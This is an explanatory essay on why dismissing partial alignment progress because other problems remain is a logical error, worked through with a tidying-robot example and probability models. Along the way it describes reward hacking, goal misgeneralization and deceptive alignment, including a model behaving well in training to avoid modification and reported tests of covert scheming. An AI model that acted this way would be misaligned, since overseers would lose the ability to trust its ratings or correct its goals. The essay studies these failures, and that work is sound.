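# Dismissing partial progress on AI alignment because other problems remain

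## The alignment problem and the parts it is divided into

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. This is difficult because developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. They choose a training objective, which is a score for how well the system is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until the score is high. A system can score well while behaving badly, or behave well in training and then differently in new situations. These problems need different solutions, so researchers divide alignment into parts. A common way to dismiss a result on one part is to point to another part that nobody has solved, and the strength of that argument depends a lot on what the parts are.

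The researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, gave a short definition: an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. The assistant may buy apples for someone who really prefers oranges, or may miss a side effect that a better-informed person would have seen. Aligned assistants make mistakes like these, because the word describes their motives and not their knowledge or ability. Christiano's sense also leaves out the work of figuring out which things are right, which other people do count as alignment, so two people who both call alignment unsolved may have different jobs in mind. (Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network.)

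### A robot that learns from ratings

Suppose a company wants to sell a household robot that tidies rooms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar example, a fictional office-cleaning robot. The example works well because, although everyone can recognise a tidy room, almost no one could define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

The company therefore has people judge the robot's work. This is an example of reward learning, which means inferring from human behaviour or judgements what goal developers should train an AI system to pursue, or build into it. In one kind, inverse reinforcement learning, somebody demonstrates a task, such as tidying a room, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. This is not much use if people can't demonstrate the task, for example because the robot has six arms.

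Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people only to compare. Applied to the tidying robot, their method goes like this. The robot acts, at first more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The robot practises to raise the reward that this model predicts, new clips go to the person, and the loop continues. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the totals over the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

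$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are equal, the model predicts an even split. If clip 1's total is one point higher, the model predicts that people will choose clip 1 73% of the time. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the choices people made.

OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and got a less elegant flip. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games they tried.

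Researchers now call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI applied it to language models in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, where people compared summaries of a text instead of video clips. RLHF later became a standard step in making chatbots, though people disagree about whether it has done more good than harm.

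The room itself appears nowhere in the formula. The only data are people's choices between clips.

### When the objective is wrong

Suppose the raters see the living room through a camera. In one clip, the robot carries the toys to the toy box. In another, it shoves them under the sofa, which takes half the time and leaves the room looking just as good. The raters prefer the faster clip, and the reward model accurately learns that they like rooms that look clean on camera. A robot that perfectly pursues this objective fills the house with hidden mess, and further training only makes it better at hiding things.

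Something close to this happened when OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. In language models, the reward model can also be wrong when the raters are right. The paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes models whose text scored very highly with the learned reward function but badly with human raters. The problem persists. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a practical daily issue" and gives the example of a model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality.

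The usual name for this is reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines it precisely and illustrates it with a cleaning robot. Cleaning each of three rooms has a true value of 1, but the training reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the bedroom and the kitchen. The training reward therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although those two are worth 2 together. In this setting, a training reward is hackable exactly when it reverses the true reward's ranking of some two sets of rooms. So a reward can have the wrong numbers and still be safe to optimise in this sense, as long as it never reverses a ranking.

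Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective that would be good if a system pursued it. Rewarding a system for making a room look clean on camera fails this test, because the system could hide the mess instead of cleaning it up.

### When the robot learns a different goal

Now suppose the company fixes the ratings. Its raters check inside the cupboards and under the sofa, and give high marks only to rooms that are tidy. But in every training house, the clutter was toys that belonged in a blue bin by the door, so "put things where the family keeps them" and "put things in the blue bin" earn the same ratings. The learning algorithm's biases and chance determine which goal the robot learns. Then a family buys the robot, and their blue bin is for recycling. The robot moves through the unfamiliar rooms without difficulty, but it throws shoes, homework and a phone into the recycling,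 which no rater ever rewarded.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes several real cases. In one, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it, steering skilfully round obstacles and incurring repeated penalties, even though its observations included the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck is a loss of ability and usually scores about zero. Following the wrong bot scored well below zero because the agent kept its abilities and applied them to the wrong goal.

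Some cases are easy to fix. Another agent trained on 25-step games full of monsters and learned to collect shields. In longer games it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone, when it should have been gathering apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had enough experience without monsters to learn to switch to apples. The tidying robot might likewise need only a wider range of training houses, though the company would first have to think of varying the color of the bins, which were all blue, and everything else that happened to be the same in all the original houses.

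Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the training objective rather than some other goal that also fitted the training data. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment. It gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where all the doors are red. In another maze, where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent might head for the doors or for the red objects. The paper deals with a narrower case than the tidying robot, a network that itself searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. Shah and colleagues dropped that requirement and judged goals by behaviour, so in their sense a robot can have the wrong goal without representing any goal internally.

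Before these terms existed, Amodei and colleagues had already distinguished wrong objectives from right objectives that were badly learned. Some researchers, including Christiano, doubt that this distinction divides the actual work cleanly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also points out that the same system can have both failures. For example, a robot could have both if its raters saw its work only through a camera and the houses it trained in all had blue bins.

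### When good behaviour is a strategy

The blue-bin robot's fault shows the first time it enters the wrong house. Hubinger and colleagues also described a fault that would stay hidden for as long as anyone was checking, which they called deceptive alignment. A system with a goal its developers didn't intend behaves well in training because it has worked out that they would otherwise change it.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds, of which only the first two are training. If it goes to B in round one, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that knows all this serves its own goal better by going to A during training. They list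 three conditions for this behaviour: a goal that extends beyond the next training update, some model of the training objective, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A tidying robot that met these conditions could get excellent ratings for years, and the ratings would be no evidence about its goal.

In 2019 this was hypothetical, and Hubinger and colleagues called their work "speculative", but some evidence from real systems has since appeared. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, ran controlled tests on several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models' behaviour was consistent with pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals, according to the news report *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*, and a new training method cut covert actions by up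 to 30 times. But The Decoder reported that the models also showed signs of detecting that they were being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Knowing what people want

A deceptively aligned robot would need to understand the family's wishes fairly well, since it has to act on them convincingly. So a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Value identification is the separate problem of producing a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people would. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research. *Value identification problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) described the task as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent".

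Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, looked for a concise definition of value identification from MIRI and found none. Barnett's own account stresses that people must be able to consult the function that rates outcomes. In the robot example, the function would take a description of any house in any state and return how good the people living there would find it. A robot can understand the family without providing this function, because it might lie or stay silent. The family can also have the function without having a robot that cares about its output. Reward learning is one way to get such a function, and since a good one could also serve as a training objective, value identification overlaps heavily with outer alignment. Someone making a typical version of the dismissal will say that learning what people want is worthless while nobody can make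 an AI care about it.

### What would remain

Even if the company gets all of this right and sells a robot that sincerely tries to do what its owner wants, some owners will want it to spy on a spouse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AI with general, human-like abilities would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

The company also has rivals, who can sell sooner if they skip the inspections under the sofa. Christiano described the general problem in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. A developer has a system whose outputs are valuable but carry some chance of disaster. If the developer doesn't use them, it leaves that value for competitors to take, so the people willing to run the risk end up in control.

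It also matters who H is. Parents and a teenager may disagree about what a tidy bedroom looks like, and Christiano's definition, which has only one operator, doesn't specify whose view the robot should follow. This kind of disagreement is much harder to resolve among billions of people, and better training methods don't obviously help.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focuses on technical measures against misuse and misalignment. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that misalignment made up about half of the total risk in the early shift from human to machine thinking. On that estimate, even a complete solution to alignment would be partial progress in reducing the total risk.

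### Where things stand in late 2026

People and companies now use capable AI agents widely, and the methods for aligning them are useful but imperfect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. In August the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a report that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". The value of partial progress is a practical question for developers in this position, who have to decide whether to pay for a method that removes most of one problem but leaves the others alone, and how far to rely on it.

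## What the argument says, and five claims it can be taken to make

Suppose the robot company's engineers have fixed the ratings, and their reward model now reliably tells tidy rooms from rooms that only look tidy. A colleague says the work was pointless, because the robot may still learn to put everything in the blue bin. Written out, the colleague's argument goes like this:

1. A safe robot needs a good training objective (X), and it also needs to pursue that objective outside the training houses (Y).
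2. Nobody knows how to guarantee Y.
3. Therefore X is worthless.

Put a superintelligent AI in place of the robot, and this is the dismissal as people make it about alignment in general.

Both premises may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Let S stand for "the robot is safe". If S requires both X and Y, and Y is missing, then the robot isn't safe:

$$S \rightarrow (X \land Y), \qquad \neg Y, \qquad \text{so } \neg S$$

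That is all the premises support. They don't address how much X is worth, so they can't establish that it is worthless. An argument of the same form would be that driving to work takes a car and petrol, the tank is empty, and therefore the car is worthless. Few people would accept this, since the owner can buy petrol tomorrow.

The argument becomes valid with the added premise that X is worth something only if somebody also solves Y, and that nobody will solve Y in time. Either half of this premise can be false. The first half is false whenever X does some good alone. For example, a safe car needs both brakes and steering, but working brakes still help a driver whose steering fails on a hill. The second half can be false because, as the empty tank example shows, a problem that is unsolved today may still be solved in time.

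Calling reward learning "worthless" also requires saying what it is worthless for. Researchers used it to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, and companies use it to help make useful chatbots, though no one has a general solution to inner alignment. Someone who dismisses reward learning usually knows this, and means that it won't help prevent a catastrophe with a much more capable system. Good chatbots don't refute that narrower claim, but the claim still depends on the extra premise.

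The reasoning also applies in reverse. If work on X is worthless because nobody has solved Y, then work on Y is worthless while X remains unsolved. Two research teams could each cite the other's open problem as a reason to stop.

### Five conclusions people draw

People who object that Y remains often mean something weaker than "X is worthless", or something else. They may be making any of at least five different claims, which need different evidence.

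The mildest claim is that X is not sufficient. A critic can support it with one believable story in which somebody solves X completely and things still go wrong. For example, a reward model that perfectly predicts human ratings is not sufficient, because a system can earn those ratings in training and pursue something else afterwards. Evan Hubinger makes a claim of this kind about current AI in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but argues that developers achieved this under easy conditions, in which people can still read what the models do and see what is wrong with it. That check would fail for a system whose actions are too complex for its overseers to understand. Hubinger doesn't conclude that the success so far was worthless.

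The claim that X has no value until somebody solves Y is much stronger. A critic would have to find that a world with only X is as bad as a world with neither. For example, a perfect account of human values would protect nobody from a superintelligent AI whose makers couldn't direct it at any goal. Even then, X might be very valuable later, so its value today depends on the chance that somebody will solve Y.

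Other critics mean that X matters less than Y, which requires an estimate of how much each matters. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that misalignment arising from pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict text, would be a catastrophic problem. Hubinger gave a 20–25% chance for misalignment from reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. By late 2025, Hubinger had cut the pretraining estimate to 1–5%. By these estimates, preventing misalignment from pretraining matters less than preventing it from long-task training, but even a 1% chance of catastrophe is worth reducing. What the next researcher should work on also depends on how much progress that researcher could make.

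Someone might instead claim that X does not help to solve Y. The test is whether methods, tools or people from work on X prove useful for Y. For instance, better ratings for chatbots might not help developers oversee an AI whose work nobody can follow. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, thinks that progress on today's models does help with aligning superintelligence, though indirectly. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) proposes building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. People could still check this model's work, and the model could then work out how to align superintelligence.

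Hubinger likes this plan but points out that developers would have to align the automated researcher too, which might already require solving some of the hard problems. Leike also reports that Anthropic's research on overseeing "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody can reliably mark the answers, made little progress despite taking up a good part of 2025. Leike thinks automated research can achieve a lot without solving this, since people can measure progress in many areas of alignment. So getting from X to Y is plausible here, but no one has done it yet.

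The most serious claim is that X does harm while Y remains unsolved. Supporting it requires evidence of a mechanism, such as evidence that companies with X release riskier systems than they otherwise would. For example, a method that removes a model's visible faults could persuade a company to release it with the hidden faults still there. The researcher Wei Dai has argued for a version of this claim. It is incompatible with the claim that X makes no difference.

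People mix these claims together in conversation. Someone says that X is useless, and when a listener objects, the speaker replies that X doesn't solve Y, which is true. Later the speaker goes back to calling X useless. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey.

Written work can invite the same confusion. The essay *You won't solve alignment without agent foundations* argues for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are. It describes some people's theoretical work as "helpful and dignified but not enough", which grants that the work has value. The next sentence criticises a different kind of work, the search for plausible-sounding stories about systems that look roughly aligned, and says the resulting proposals "don't attack the problem". A hurried reader could take both remarks to mean that the work is useless, but only the second comes close to saying so.

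### A bridge, a smoke alarm and a pair of drugs

Some of the five claims can be true while others are false, as three simple cases show. In the first, a bridge reaches from the east bank to the middle of a river (X), but the western half is missing (Y). In the second, a family installs a smoke alarm upstairs (X) while the one downstairs has a dead battery (Y). In the third, chemists have made one drug (X) of a pair that cures a disease only when patients take both, and nobody has made the other (Y).

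| Claim | Half a bridge | A second smoke alarm | One drug of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is not sufficient | True | True, since smoke from the kitchen may reach it late | True |
| X has no value until Y is solved | True for crossing the river | False | True for curing patients |
| X matters less than Y | False, since a crossing takes both halves | Perhaps, if most fires start downstairs | False, since a cure takes both drugs |
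| X does not help to solve Y | Partly false, since crews can carry materials along it | True | False, since chemists can use it to test possible partners |
| X does harm while Y is open | Only if someone drives off the end | Only if the family stops replacing batteries | True if patients take it alone and it has side effects |

An upstairs smoke alarm is most useful when the downstairs one is dead, so the dismissal gets this case backwards. The family is right to buy the new alarm even though it does nothing to repair the old one. So even a critic who shows that X doesn't help with Y hasn't shown that X is worthless.

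In the drug example, the first drug cures nobody until its partner exists. But chemists need the first drug to recognise the partner, because the partner alone would cure nobody either. So the first drug is essential to the research even though it can't help patients today.

The half-bridge is the best case for the dismissal, and even there, the sensible advice is to build the other half. It would be foolish to spend more on the half that already stands. Some people who say that X is useless probably mean that researchers have done enough on X and that the next pound should go to Y. That is reasonable to argue about, but it doesn't affect whether the earlier money was well spent.

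Much of the disagreement about reward learning is over which of these cases it resembles. For a household robot whose mistakes the family can see and correct, better ratings do some good immediately, as the alarm does. Critics who have superintelligence in mind think reward learning is more like half a bridge. Both views could be right, since they are about different systems.

### Nirvana, goalposts and streetlights

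The dismissal is a slightly different mistake from the nirvana fallacy, though a common reply is to call it that. The name comes from the economist Harold Demsetz's 1969 article "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint". Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the central passage. Demsetz objected to economists who presented policy as a choice "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement", found a gap between the two, and concluded that the existing arrangement was inefficient. He wanted them to compare real arrangements with one another. They could still use an ideal as a standard if they measured every real option against it.

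Demsetz's main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, and that government or some other non-profit body would have to pay for research. Demsetz replied that examining the market alone can't show whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other. Demsetz did acknowledge that Arrow's last few paragraphs discuss some problems with government funding. He also pointed out that mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost too much, and that nobody calls mining inefficient merely because some ore remains.

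Someone commits the nirvana fallacy by rejecting a real option because it falls short of an ideal that isn't available. Someone who dismisses partial progress complains that one part of a solution lacks another part, which may be obtainable, as petrol is for an engine. The two mistakes coincide when a critic rejects a safer training method because it isn't a complete solution, and the company then uses a worse method instead. Demsetz's advice to compare real alternatives is useful there. But it doesn't always favour the partial solution, because not building superintelligence yet is also a real alternative, at least in principle. Someone who prefers that to building with partial safeguards isn't committing the nirvana fallacy.

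Moving the goalposts means changing the standard after somebody has met it. Suppose a critic says the robot will be fit for sale once it stops hiding toys under the sofa. The company manages this, and the critic, without acknowledging it, unfairly claims that the real test was always the blue bin. A critic who listed both problems at the start has not moved the goalposts, but would still be wrong to call the first solution worthless. Standards can also change for good reasons. OpenAI was right to add tests after its limited internal use of a model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. To be honest about such a change, one has to say that the requirement is new and give credit for meeting the old one.

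The streetlight effect is the tendency of researchers to choose a problem because it is easy to study rather than because it matters. The name comes from a joke about a drunkard who drops a key in the dark and looks for it under a lamp because the light is better there. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) argues that much of AI safety does this. It says that making today's AI products behave well attracts more work than making superintelligence safe, because product work suits the companies' existing skills, gives quick experimental feedback, makes money, and is easier for funders to judge.

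Genetics provides some evidence that an early success can hold a field back. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* reports that diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where early efforts had failed. To test whether the early evidence caused this difference, the researchers used the overlap between human and mouse genes, which makes some genes cheaper to study for reasons unrelated to their promise. They also ran a laboratory experiment, in which revealing the value of an enticing project led to fewer breakthroughs. Participants relied more on what others found and gathered less new data. This doesn't show that the promising genes were worthless, and alignment may not work like genetics, but the result is a reason to keep some people searching elsewhere after a method like RLHF succeeds.

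The streetlight effect and the dismissal are opposite errors that can both start from the observation that X is easier than Y. Researchers under the streetlight put too much work into X because they treat ease as if it were importance. Someone who makes the dismissal sees only the importance of what remains, and so counts X as nothing. Critics of streetlight research can easily overshoot into the dismissal. If too many people work on X, some of them should move to Y, but they don't need to discard what they learned from X.

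### When it is fair to bring up the other problem

Researchers can also dismiss their own ideas this way. Christiano wrote in 2021 that, with a problem as big as alignment, it is "easy to bounce off of every solution" because none of them handles the whole problem immediately. A researcher who drops every idea for this reason may drop several that would have worked together. Christiano's remedy was to split off a subproblem. Solving it is progress, and a researcher who gets stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the full problem too, but now has an easier problem to work on. This is good advice as long as the subproblem really is part of the full problem. Otherwise, a researcher could spend years on a puzzle that only resembles alignment, and an objection about Y might reveal the mistake.

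"But Y remains" is also a proper reply when someone claims that X is sufficient. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso thinks current strategies will be enough, but the article argues that the hardest problem, overseeing systems smarter than people, remains untouched.

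It doesn't settle the matter, though. Garriga-Alonso thinks current methods will be enough because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. On this view, new models cost so much and improve so gradually that no single one will gain a decisive advantage. A critic therefore has to show that Y is a further requirement and that trial and error won't meet it.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "alignment". *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* objects that the word used to mean making even vastly superhuman minds safe, but now often means getting AI systems to do roughly what people ask. A company can then truthfully report great progress on alignment in the easier sense, and its audience may conclude that superintelligence is nearly safe. The essay advises asking which sense a speaker means. In a footnote, it grants that work on products could help,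 and might be part of a path to safety, provided the plan deals with superintelligence at some stage.

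## What one solution is worth when every part is needed

If aligning a very capable AI really is like the half-bridge or the pair of drugs, solving X prevents no disaster until somebody also solves Y. In that case, the current value of solving X depends on how likely each solution is and how the two chances combine.

Let p be the chance that somebody solves X in time, and q the chance that somebody solves Y in time. If the two are independent, so that success at one is no guide to success at the other, the chance of overall success is

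$$P = pq$$

Each percentage point added to p adds q points to P. If Y is hard, with q = 0.1, work that raises p from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.05, a gain of three points. If Y were easier, with q = 0.8, the same work would raise the chance of success from 0.16 to 0.40, a gain of 24 points. So critics are right that a hard Y makes work on X less valuable, in this case by a factor of eight.

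It is tempting to conclude that people should leave X and work on Y. Taking logarithms shows why that doesn't follow:

$$\log P = \log p + \log q$$

Work on X changes only p. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the chance of success by 2.5 for any q above zero. Doubling either p or q doubles the chance of success, so the choice between them depends on which takes fewer resources.

### What a doubling costs

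Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.1, and each percentage point costs £1 million on X and £5 million on Y. Doubling p costs £20 million and doubling q costs £50 million. A funder with £30 million can raise p to 0.5, and the chance of success to 5%. Spending the same money on Y would raise q to 0.16, and the chance of success to only 3.2%. The money should therefore go to X, even though Y is the harder problem.

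This doesn't last. Once p has reached 0.5, one more doubling would solve X completely, and it would cost £50 million, the same as doubling q. From there the funder does best by splitting any further money evenly. And if points on Y had cost £1.5 million instead of £5 million, the funder should have started with Y. (Real costs wouldn't be this steady, and nobody knows them.)

A better reason to leave X is that it is nearly finished. If p is already 0.9, completely solving X would multiply the chance of success by only 1.11.

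The absolute gain matters when someone compares alignment with something else. A charity choosing between alignment research and malaria nets should care whether its money buys three points or 24, and so should a government choosing between alignment research and slowing down AI development. So if Y is hard, that is a reason to consider leaving both problems for something else, but a much weaker reason to move from X to Y.

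Birnbaum's importance measure is a standard way for reliability engineers to judge which part of a machine matters most. It is the rate at which the system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes. Vatn (2021) explains in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes, that it also equals the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if this one works and fails if it fails. When a system needs every component, a component's importance is the product of all the other components' reliabilities. With two parts, the importance of X is therefore q, the reliability of the other part.

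In the example, X has an importance of 0.1 and Y has an importance of 0.2, so the harder problem ranks higher by this measure, as it does for the critic. But the measure leaves out the resources required, and a point on Y takes five times as many as a point on X while doing only twice as much good. Vatn also describes improvement potential, the gain from replacing a component with a perfect one. A perfect solution to X would add 8 points and a perfect solution to Y would add 18, but this measure also leaves out the resources required.

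### Kremer's restaurants and rocket parts

The product rule has had a long career in economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used it to model work in which one mistake can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer gives each worker a skill level between 0 and 1. Write s₁ to sₙ for the skills of the n workers, one per task, and B for output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

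$$E(y) = nB \cdot s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n$$

A skill of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of making the product worthless. It can also mean that the worker always leaves the product with 95% of its value. So the same formula covers both an attempt at a full solution that might fail and an incomplete solution that someone already has.

Small differences in skill compound quickly under this rule. Ten workers with a skill of 0.95 produce about 60% of the product's possible value, while ten with a skill of 0.90 produce about 35%. Kremer uses this to help explain why rich countries are so much more productive than poor ones.

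Improving one worker is also worth most when the others are already good. A firm with excellent staff in every other job will therefore pay the most for an excellent last recruit, and good workers end up together. This is why McDonald's doesn't hire famous chefs. Likewise, a better training objective is worth most to a developer with a good chance of solving everything else. Progress on Y therefore makes earlier progress on X more valuable. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, a critic should value the old work on X more highly, even though that work hasn't changed.

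### When the weakest part sets the limit

Under a harsher rule, the result is only as good as the worse of the two parts:

$$P = \min(p, q)$$

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied this rule for public goods, things a whole community shares. It applies when any one person can limit the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. If each family on an island builds one stretch of a dike, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, and no family can make up for a neighbour's low stretch by building its own higher. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by much less under this rule than when contributions add up, and thought this helped to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour.

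The two rules give very different answers for the same work on X:

| Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 | Success when q = 0.1 | Success when q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.16 to 0.40 |
| Weakest-link rule | 0.1 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The weakest-link rule supports the dismissal when Y is hard, since the work on X then gains nothing. When Y is easier, X is the weaker part, and work on it gains the full 30 points, more than under the product rule. If somebody later raises q from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of success will rise to 0.5 only if the work on X is already done. Otherwise it will stop at 0.2.

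Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's strict minimum as the extreme of a wider class of "weaker-link" cases. The product rule is similar but milder, because adding a point to the better part still helps, though less than adding one to the worse part.

Engineers have confused the two rules. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, repeat a report that Germany's first ten V-1 missiles all exploded on the launch pad or came down early in the English Channel, despite careful work and high-quality parts. According to a textbook footnote reposted by Technocrazed, the designers had assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its least reliable component. When this proved too optimistic, they tried the average of all the reliabilities, which was even further off. The correct rule was to multiply the reliabilities, which engineers now call Lusser's law after the mathematician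 Robert Lusser. If the parts fail independently, a missile with 100 essential parts, each 99% reliable, works only 37% of the time.

The chain comparison was still in use after the V-1. *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977) says that reliability engineers once saw little sense in making some links of a chain much stronger than the rest, and that they tended to think about complex electronics in the same way. Dismissing partial progress on alignment applies the same reasoning to research problems. The reasoning works for a chain under a steady load, which always breaks at its weakest link. But when electronic parts fail by chance, the strong ones sometimes fail too, so each improvement to one of them makes the whole system fail less often.

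Alignment has some of each. The product rule better suits the question of whether researchers will solve each problem in time, which is largely a matter of chance. A finished system under attack is more like the dike, because an attacker looks for any weakness, and fixing one gains nothing while another remains open. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky, warns of "holes that only show up under adverse optimization pressure", which ordinary testing misses. An AI looking for ways around its restrictions would apply that kind of pressure, so people who expect such an AI have more reason to think in terms of weakest links than people who expect ordinary faults.

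### When the two problems are connected

So far the chances have been independent, and in alignment they probably aren't. In general,

$$P(X \text{ and } Y) = P(X) \times P(Y \mid X)$$

where the last term is the chance that somebody solves Y, given that somebody has solved X. Suppose this is 0.3, while the chance of solving Y without X is only 0.05. If P(X) is 0.2, the overall chance of solving Y is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, which is 0.1. A critic who asks only how likely Y is will hear the same 10% as before. But the chance of success is now 0.06 instead of 0.02, and raising P(X) to 0.5 takes it to 0.15. The same work on X gains nine points where it used to gain three.

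This holds only if solving X causes the improvement, for example because the new methods or tools also work on Y. Jan Leike's plan, in which a trustworthy automated researcher helps to align more capable systems, depends on such a connection. Success on X and Y might instead be correlated only because alignment as a whole is either easy or hard. In that case, extra work on X wouldn't make Y any easier, and the calculation above would overstate the value of solving X.

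A critic can also use dependence to argue against work on X. Perhaps any theory good enough to make an AI pursue a chosen goal would also show people how to choose the goal. Then anyone who solves Y also gets X, and separate work on X adds nothing. This brings back the weakest-link rule. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, the chance of having both is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 when p rises to 0.5. The dismissal would then be correct because a solution to Y includes X, but the critic would have to argue for that, since it doesn't follow from Y being difficult.

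### A solution on the shelf

The parts can be solved at different times. If researchers solve X in 2027 and Y in 2035, the solution to X becomes useful in 2035, provided it still applies. New kinds of AI system may make it obsolete before then. If the chance of that is 3% each year, the solution has about a 78% chance of still applying in 2035, compared with about 43% if the yearly chance is 10%.

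How long a solution stays useful depends on what it consists of. A reward model trained on one household robot is probably useless for the next design. The method of learning from people's comparisons has lasted much longer, having been used on simulated robots and later on chatbots.

Postponing X until someone has solved Y is risky when there is a deadline. If X takes eight years and Y takes seven, two teams working at the same time finish in eight years, while solving one after the other takes fifteen. Anyone who expects dangerous systems within ten years needs to start on X before Y is solved and accept the risk that the work will be wasted.

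Without a deadline, the order matters because the team can stop after an early failure and save the cost of the remaining work. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a ruined item before wasting more labour on it. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. Suppose that X and Y each cost £30 million to attempt, with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.1, and that a failed attempt is final. Starting with X costs £45 million on average, because the team goes on to Y half the time. Starting with Y costs £33 million on average, for the same overall chance of success. So "try Y first" can be sound advice for a patient funder, because Y is more likely to fail.

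### Counting in log-odds

When P is very small, even a large proportional increase can be too small to show in rounded percentages. In MIRI's dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that is building trading drones, and she asks Coral, a security expert, to help make them secure, though the head of the project isn't worried about security. Amber argues that going from a 0% to a 10% chance of a secure product would be very valuable. Coral replies that the odds against the project are more like 1,000,000 to 1, and that some tactful advice might cut them to 200,000 to 1. Success would then be about five times as likely, but its chance would still round to 0.0%. For a project that started at 15%, Coral thinks it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

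The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds, L:

$$L = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The second formula is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. It is almost flat when P is near 0, steepest when P is one half, and almost flat again near 1. Its slope is

$$\frac{dP}{dL} = P(1-P)$$

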